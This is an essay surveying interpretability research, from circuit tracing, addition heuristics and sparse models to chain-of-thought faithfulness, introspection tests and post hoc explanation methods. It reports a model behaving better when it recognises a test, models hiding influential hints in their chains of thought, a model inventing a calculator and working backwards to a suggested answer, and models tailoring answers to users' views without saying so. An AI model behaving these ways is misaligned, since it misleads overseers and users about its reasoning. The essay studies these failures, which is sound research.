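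Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. The cross-layer version was far simpler because it replaced the path with features in the first layer. But if the original model uses the longer process, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

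A graph may also not apply when the same question is reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders and transcoders on five small open-weight models to compare the 20 strongest features for a sentence before and after paraphrasing it. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the two lists shared roughly 11 to 18 features on average, depending on the model and method. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the lists shared roughly 5 to 14. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to ones about workplace culture.

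Part of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, one of the five, changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word paraphrases, so its features should sometimes change too. The results still suggest that researchers should trace several wordings of a question before claiming to know how a model answers it.

A more general explanation would describe connections that hold for every prompt. Turner and colleagues call this an ambitious hope to read a network like a computer program. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such connections to a feature that makes the model name a game, but interference in the running vector made many unrelated concepts look strongly connected to it. Giving more weight to features that are often active together made the list of connected concepts more sensible. But it would also hide any feature that prevents another from becoming active,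 since the two would rarely be active together.

### Adding with many rules of thumb

A study of simple addition shows what a fairly complete explanation might look like. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features represented the approximate size of the answer, and some of these responded to sums of about 92. Another group represented the final digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The two groups combined to produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong final digit.

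This fits an earlier proposal, described by Ameisen and colleagues, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues reached this conclusion by studying individual neurons. Each heuristic is a rule of thumb that favours, for example, answers in a certain range or with a certain ending, and many heuristics support the correct answer at once. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules among their features, and could also see how simple rules fed into more precise ones. Almost no features represented the full answer until the last layers.

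The model needs a list of special cases partly because of how its features work. A feature adds one number for the first operand, one for the second and a constant, and becomes active if the total is above zero. To detect a sum of 5, a feature must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for these two must be above zero. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four operands in the same positions, so the feature's totals for them add up to the same positive amount. At least one of those totals must therefore be above zero, which means the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

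The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Final digits can be paired in 55 ways if their order doesn't matter. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. If a complete explanation has to include all of them, it is too long to keep in mind while checking a sum.

A shorter description might cover most of the list. Ameisen and colleagues mention work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly as waves, much like the small networks that learned modular addition. The waves explain many of the rules together, but not the ones for numbers that begin with particular digits. A one-sentence summary is also useful: "it estimates the size and works out the final digit separately." The doubters are right that the full mechanism is long, but someone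 who wants to know why the model said 95 may not need it.

Addition is also unusually easy to study, because the researchers could test their features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They made many mistakes when they first labelled features from ordinary text, such as taking the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to find.

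### When two circuits fit equally well

More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly. Suppose a network contains both the pair of counting neurons and the pair of comparing neurons from the earlier examples, adds their outputs, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. Each pair contributes 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so either pair alone would produce the same answers as the whole network.

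If an engineer removes the counting neurons, all four answers stay the same, so she may conclude that the network works by comparing. Another engineer removes the comparing neurons and concludes that it works by counting. The two circuits they have found share no neurons. Each circuit produces every answer on its own, and removing any of its neurons makes it give wrong answers.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for such ambiguity in small trained networks. They used simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if people only want to predict and control a network.

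Other inputs can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. For (0.5, 0.5), the counting neurons in the combined network give 1 and the comparing neurons give 0, so the network's "yes" depends entirely on counting. In other cases, the best explanation is that two mechanisms work side by side, as with the two routes to "Austin". Ambiguity is a more serious problem when researchers stop at the first circuit that passes their tests, because they may never learn that there was another.

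### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Engineers could avoid some of this work by training networks that are easier to trace. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then found the circuit for a task by removing everything the model didn't need to perform it.

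In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit first detects quotation marks and distinguishes single from double. An attention step then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model predicts a matching one. A person can follow all of these steps, and the connections are the model's own rather than those of a replacement model.

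Setting more of the sparse models' weights to zero made their circuits easier to read but made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gemma 3 27B has at least several hundred times as many. The researchers also had some preliminary success using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. This would be more useful than replacing ordinary models, since companies are unlikely to give up much capability for readable circuits.

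### Why two leading teams changed their aims

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach", though it might work with enough time and investment. The team also thought it had wasted effort during 2024, when it spent much of the year improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations without knowing how accurate they had to be for any practical purpose. It now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, where success would suggest progress towards safer AI.

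Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, where the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could make the model less aware that it was in a test without knowing how it recognised one. Subtracting a direction may have other effects on a model, so the 8% is rough, but it was clearly more informative than the 0%.

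Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had already lowered his expectations when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. According to the interview's summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful alongside other techniques. That would be enough to notice many dangerous plans, but it would be less useful for explaining a decision. A method that finds each concept 90% of the time, independently of the others, will find all five concepts in a five-step chain only 59% of the time.

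Some readers of the DeepMind post worried about the change. One argued that researchers rarely know in advance what a scientific breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton could not have justified his work by its likely benefits. Another commenter had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

Anthropic's team has since also turned towards near-term safety work. Lindsey says one reason is a concern that more of models' thinking may happen without appearing in the text they write, so people will catch fewer problems by reading it. The team still does basic research, including on how to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

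Some newer tools identify the steps without tracing the connections between them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. For the question about Dallas, such a tool might show that the model represents "Texas" at a middle layer, but not what produced that representation. This output is often enough for someone who wants to know which concepts a model represented, and is much quicker to read than a graph with hundreds of parts.

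The changes at DeepMind and Anthropic are evidence that full explanations are hard to get and that partial ones are already useful. They are weaker evidence that full explanations are impossible, because both teams also wanted results soon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, still lists the attempt at complete understanding as one of six current approaches in the field.

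### Predicting the model's mistakes

According to University of Oxford's *survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026), the survey proposes judging explanations on whether they are accurate, complete, consistent, open to testing and easy to understand. These aims can conflict. The acronym graph with 236 parts was more complete than the one with 27, but few people would find it easier to understand.

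An explanation of a model matters most for whether it lets people predict the model's behaviour, which researchers could test. They would write an explanation of how a model does some task, short enough to read in an hour, and ask people without access to the model to use it to predict the model's answers to new questions. A comparison group would get examples of the model's earlier answers but no explanation.

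The questions used to test an explanation would have to include ones the model gets wrong. If it answers 950 out of 1,000 sums correctly, someone who always predicts the right answer will score 95% without knowing anything about the model, so the 50 mistakes are much more informative. If the model estimates the size of a sum and works out the final digit separately, and its errors usually come from the size estimate, most wrong answers should be off by a multiple of ten. Only about one in ten random mistakes would be. A very good explanation would also predict which sums the model gets wrong.

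People should also have to predict what happens when someone changes the wording of a question or switches off part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues say that ideally they could predict how changing any feature would affect any other. For now, their predictions are reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

The optimists would be right if short explanations clearly helped people predict the model across many kinds of task, and the doubters if people needed thousands of rules before their predictions improved much, even if every rule was readable. Researchers should choose the tasks at random before they trace anything, because a method that works for a quarter of prompts can look perfect if they choose the prompts afterwards.

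## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be believed

Tracing how a model reached one answer takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asking the model for its reasons takes seconds. If the bank assessed applications with a language model, the rejected applicant could ask why and get a clear paragraph about her low income and her recent move. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought.

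Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

But the applicant's paragraph is also an output of the network, and explaining why the model wrote it is as hard as explaining why it rejected her. The paragraph can't have caused the rejection, because the model wrote it afterwards. A chain of thought can affect the answer, since the model reads it while producing the answer, but the model may also use information it never wrote down.

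Training does little to make either kind of text accurate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an early method, STaR, which has a model write many chains of thought, keeps those that end in the right answer and trains the model on them. Newer reasoning models learn on a much larger scale, but the reward still depends largely on the final answer. A model that reaches the right answer by working it out in the text earns the same reward as one that recognises the answer immediately and writes a plausible derivation it never used. Developers also reward the responses people prefer, but the raters can't see the model's activations, so they can only judge whether an explanation sounds right.

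### Adding in one way and describing another

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But tracing had shown that it used two separate paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its final digit.

The model had learned to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions of carrying that people have written. Its own method of adding, which nobody had described, developed instead because it reduced the error during training. The design of a transformer would allow a more accurate explanation, since attention gives later tokens access to what the model computed at earlier ones. But training did little to reward the model for using that access to describe its own method.

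The model's reply that it carried the one would be fine in a maths lesson, but it could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A model that carried would get the tens digit wrong mainly in sums that need a carry, whereas one that estimates the size of the answer could also get it wrong in a sum like 32 + 54, which needs no carry.

Written working can be accurate too. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku really did go through the square root of 64, as its text indicated. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it couldn't do directly. It sometimes claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76, if the angle is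 in radians.)

The researchers checked this by suggesting different answers. The model's working on the cosine problem changed to reach whatever answer the user had suggested, while its working on the square root problem always reached the correct result. A reader who saw only one of the cosine solutions would have struggled to notice anything wrong.

### Planted hints

Most evidence on chains of thought comes from an experiment that doesn't require looking inside the model:

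1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues used this design in 2025 with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

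Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including some released in late 2025 and early 2026, with 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
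| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% in 2025 to 74.8% in 2026, but this doesn't show that models became much more open. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. The definition alone can change the result greatly. For the figures in the table, a language model judged whether the text relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, counted 97.3% of the professor hints as acknowledged instead of 53.9%. A text that mentions the professor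 but argues for the same answer on other grounds could be counted by the second method and not by the first.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but final answers are usually short and might omit the hint for the same reason they omit most of the working.

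Real influences are often less obvious than a note about a professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views, then asked them about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Sometimes the models got a plain summary of these views, and sometimes they had to infer them from emails, notes or browsing history. The information was either in the user's message or in material that another program returned.

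Gema and colleagues took the answers that sided with the user and counted how many of their chains of thought recorded a decision to do so. For every model, the share was highest for a plain summary in the user's message and lowest for raw material from another program. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the share fell by 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, when the same text came from another program instead of the user's message. This is worrying for the bank, whose model would get most of its information about applicants from other programs.

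Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position when it wasn't given the information. They also tried telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two sources for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less about the user's message.

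Chains of thought can be misleading even without planted information. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to the reverse question, giving a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models did this less often than other models.

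### When the model needs the written steps

The hints in these experiments were so easy to use that a model hardly needs to write anything down to use one, such as a statement that a professor prefers answer C. But a model runs through its layers only once for each token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing that token. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next run can start from that result. On a hard problem, the text is therefore part of the calculation, and changing it may change the answer.

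Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard problems in *Reasoning Theater*. They cut off a model's chains of thought at various points and tried to predict its final answer in two ways. A small trained network, called a probe, used the model's activations up to the cut, while a second language model used only the text. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has probably already settled on it and is writing reasoning it no longer needs.

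They scored this by comparing how fast the two predictions improved as the text went on. A score near 0 means that they improved together:

| Model | Mostly recall questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On the science questions, it saved 30%, so some of the text was unnecessary even on hard questions. But passages where a model changed course or expressed a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe also found large changes in the predicted answer, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

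METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with hints to the answers. To use one hint, a model had to count the characters in a line of Latin and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs with hints that models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the hint.

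This is strong evidence that necessary calculations appear in the text, but METR's standard was fairly loose, requiring only that the steps be there. A model could pass by writing that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed, even when the clue was complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them write more about the clues.

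A chain of thought can be useful for some purposes even if it gives a false account of the model's reasoning. Another language model, which saw the chains of thought but not the clues, recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. Gema and colleagues had much less success using a language model to detect answers adapted to a user's views. When it compared an adapted answer with an unadapted one, it scored the adapted answer higher only 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer helped by at most two percentage points. A maths answer without a proper derivation is easy to spot, but a model can adapt an opinion without any calculation.

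*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some explanations that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. A text that leaves out the professor may still describe other considerations that affected the answer. This is a reasonable objection to calling the text false, but it doesn't help the applicant if the text omits the reason she was rejected.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat a model's written reasoning as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. This fits the evidence from hard problems well. People can learn a lot from someone's rough notes, but they wouldn't expect the notes to include the work the writer did in their head.

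Models are also getting better at doing steps without writing them down. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra, a recent frontier model, does elementary steps internally and writes out only the higher-level ones. Stronger models could use these compressed texts almost without loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained. Even if a model today writes out every important step of a hard problem, a better model may write out fewer of them.

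### Asking a model about its activations

A model might still be able to report on its internal states if researchers asked it directly, but they would need a way to check whether the report was true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore created states whose content was known in advance. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while it read a new prompt, which explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

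When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

In one odd failure, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because they required the model to do something it had never encountered in training.

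Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking the model for its reasons. A researcher inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. But if the researcher also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The experiment also shows that a researcher can make such a report wrong by planting an intention that the model then claims as its own.

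Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across various prompts. The ability came largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), researchers trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to report injected concepts, and it could also name concepts that hadn't appeared in its training.

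Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. A model might notice only that something is unusual, without representing anything about its own internal state. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open-weight models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

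Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. Their objection leaves part of Lindsey's result unexplained, since a general alarm would not have enabled the model to name the right concept. But naming it may require only that the concept influences the model's next words, which happens in any ordinary answer.

A model's report about itself can depend as much on the wording of the question as on its activations. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to report separately what it saw in an image and what researchers had injected into its activations. The model kept the two apart in 34.7% of trials. The rate fell to 10% when the researchers left out one sentence explaining the difference, and to zero when they asked about the injection before the image. The model never reported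 an injection when there was none with any of these wordings, so a lack of false alarms doesn't mean that a model will notice most injections.

Experiments without injections have had mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first was more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that the examples didn't contain. But Song and colleagues found that when a model judged whether sentences were grammatical, its judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

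Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is the most relevant to the loan applicant. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models could then report those weights accurately. A bank's model might similarly be able to report how much income usually counts. But that report could come from stored knowledge about its habits, just as a person may know that they usually buy the cheaper wine. It wouldn't establish that income decided this particular case.

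Even if a model could detect injected concepts perfectly, much of that question would remain unanswered. The model could tell the applicant that "low income" was active, but this would identify only one part of the process, and she would still need to know whether that part changed the decision.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often give wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

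Language models have made a similar mistake. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes, the correct answer came first in every example question in the prompt. The models began to favour the first answer to new questions, and Young notes that their explanations never mentioned such influences. Like the shoppers, they gave sensible but untrue reasons.

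We can reasonably demand more from a model than from a loan officer, who might also be wrong about why she rejected someone, because we have better ways to check the model. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but they couldn't return one shopper to the same moment and reorder the stockings. Researchers can rerun a model from exactly the same state and change one thing. They can also record every activation, which is why Singh and colleagues think evidence about the mechanism is a realistic standard for claims about introspection in models.

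The bank's engineer could use this to check the model's paragraph about income. She would first have to find the activations that represent a low income, which the paragraph doesn't identify. She could then weaken them and see whether the model still rejects the application. If it doesn't, the paragraph was right that income mattered. If it does, either income made no difference or something else was enough by itself to cause the rejection, and she would have to change other activations to find out which.

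## Whether testing from outside can replace looking inside

The bank's engineer can run that check only because she has the network's weights. A regulator or a customer usually doesn't have them, and even the engineer couldn't check thousands of decisions this way. It would be much easier if people could judge the network by its answers alone.

Reliabilists think that testing a system from outside can often replace looking inside it. They hold that a system that has proved accurate in good tests deserves trust, even if nobody understands how it works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees for decisions that can seriously harm people, and wants courts, hospitals and banks to use models that are readable from the start. Other researchers keep the opaque network but add a separate method to explain its decisions from outside.

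### Trusting a network like a drug

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes reliabilism as the argument that, for consistency, AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. It cites the philosopher Alex John London as a supporter.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff may believe its results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show whether it does:

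- its results match known solutions and experimental data
- they don't depend on arbitrary features of the model
- it has a good record in use
- experts endorse it

Durán and Jongsma also criticise using a second program to explain a network, because people would need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to such programs but not to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than this argument suggests, since they later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

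Doctors can disagree about what to do even when an algorithm's results are reliable. Suppose one correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the results instead of following them blindly.

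Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that make it right. In *Justifiability and AI*, they conclude that people can trust a model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them. The bank could then defend a rejection by pointing to the applicant's low income, whatever information the network had used. But if the network rejected her because of her address, and would have accepted someone equally poor from another street, her income would only be an excuse.

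### Readable models with the same accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. One of her examples is the US courts' program COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate:

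1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, for instance, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

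A judge can see immediately that the seriousness of the current charge is not a factor in these rules. According to Rudin, it is not a factor in COMPAS either, and many judges may not know this. A long form is also more likely to contain mistakes. With 130 entries and a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network. A credit-scoring competition in 2018 is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and to explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and her own team won a prize with one.

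She thinks such models exist for many tasks because most datasets allow many equally good models. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 past applicants. The first is right on 55 of them and the second on the other 45, so the first is one percentage point more accurate. But if the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. We can't tell from this data which model is better, so the bank might as well use the one it can read.

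Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models that come close to the best accuracy. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that she and her collaborators had since proved that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Loan data, for example, are noisy because two people with identical forms may fare differently if one of them falls ill.

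Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records going back to the 19th century. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. But engineers who could read the simple models noticed mistakes in the records, and correcting these helped far more than changing the algorithm.

The argument is weakest for images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels is unlikely to work. The data is also less noisy, since most people agree on whether a photo shows a sparrow, so differences between models are easier to detect. Rudin accepts that images are harder, but describes a network that compares parts of a bird photo with parts of its training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based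 on. But the similarities are also computed by a network, so a reader can see which heads were matched but not why they were scored as similar.

A language model that can give every country's capital and explain most of tax law has to store all that information, so no short list of rules can match it. The Rashomon set for language may contain many models but no short ones. It could still contain a large model organised well enough for people to read, but when OpenAI tried to build one by removing most connections, the model became worse at predicting text.

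Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. This seems reasonable for the bank, and it doesn't require readable models to exist for every task. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are.

### Explanations fitted around one decision

If the bank keeps its network, it can fit a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one application. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for this, LIME. It makes many altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a formula to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.

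Suppose the network gives an applicant with a low income and a recent move a 90% probability of rejection. With only two entries, LIME can try every combination:

| Low income | Recent move | Weight | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 90% | 86% |
| yes | no | ½ | 50% | 59% |
| no | yes | ½ | 30% | 39% |
| no | no | ¼ | 30% | 12% |

The best-fitting formula starts at 12% and adds 47 percentage points for a low income and 27 for a recent move. It correctly ranks income first, but doesn't show that the move matters only when income is low. It also understates the effect of a higher income alone, which would lower her probability by 60 points.

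With equal weights for all four versions, the formula would add 40 and 20 points instead, so the explanation depends partly on the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with the network. A real form has too many combinations to try, so LIME samples some of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear formula can predict any number, so it may produce probabilities above 100%.

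Shapley values, an idea from game theory, share out the 60-point difference between the applicant's 90% and the 30% for someone with neither problem. Each entry's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the entries. If the low income comes first, it adds 20 points and the move then adds 40. If the move comes first, it adds nothing and the low income then adds 60. On average, income contributes 40 points and the move 20. With 20 entries there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values.

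Rudin objects that an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the explanation uses the same information as the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores from a program called COMPAS, and concluded that the program depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so such a formula could fit well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

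Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026) reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* that an approximate explanation can still help doctors use a system and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. They are right that an inexact explanation can be useful, but whether it helps has to be tested case by case. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations may raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how doctors see and interpret them.

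### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the network's answer. Many methods calculate how much a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for that answer. This calculation uses the network's weights but doesn't require anyone to understand them.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same for the same photo of a dog. Researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't notice the similarity.

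In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights contain what the network has learned, so the map should change. For the model 3x1 − x2, a map based on slopes is just the pair of weights, 3 and −1, so new weights give a new map. In real networks, they randomised the weights all at once, progressively through the layers, and one layer at a time. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the weights. Such a map may still trace the outline of a bird well, as can a program that only finds edges.

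A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog may be labeled as a ship. The map should change in this test too if it reflects what the network learned from the labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. In new tests, each image contained several objects, but only one determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and passing it isn't either because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary network looks like.

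Some newer networks produce the map as part of their own calculation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such image model, whose maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised its weights.

### What attributions cannot establish

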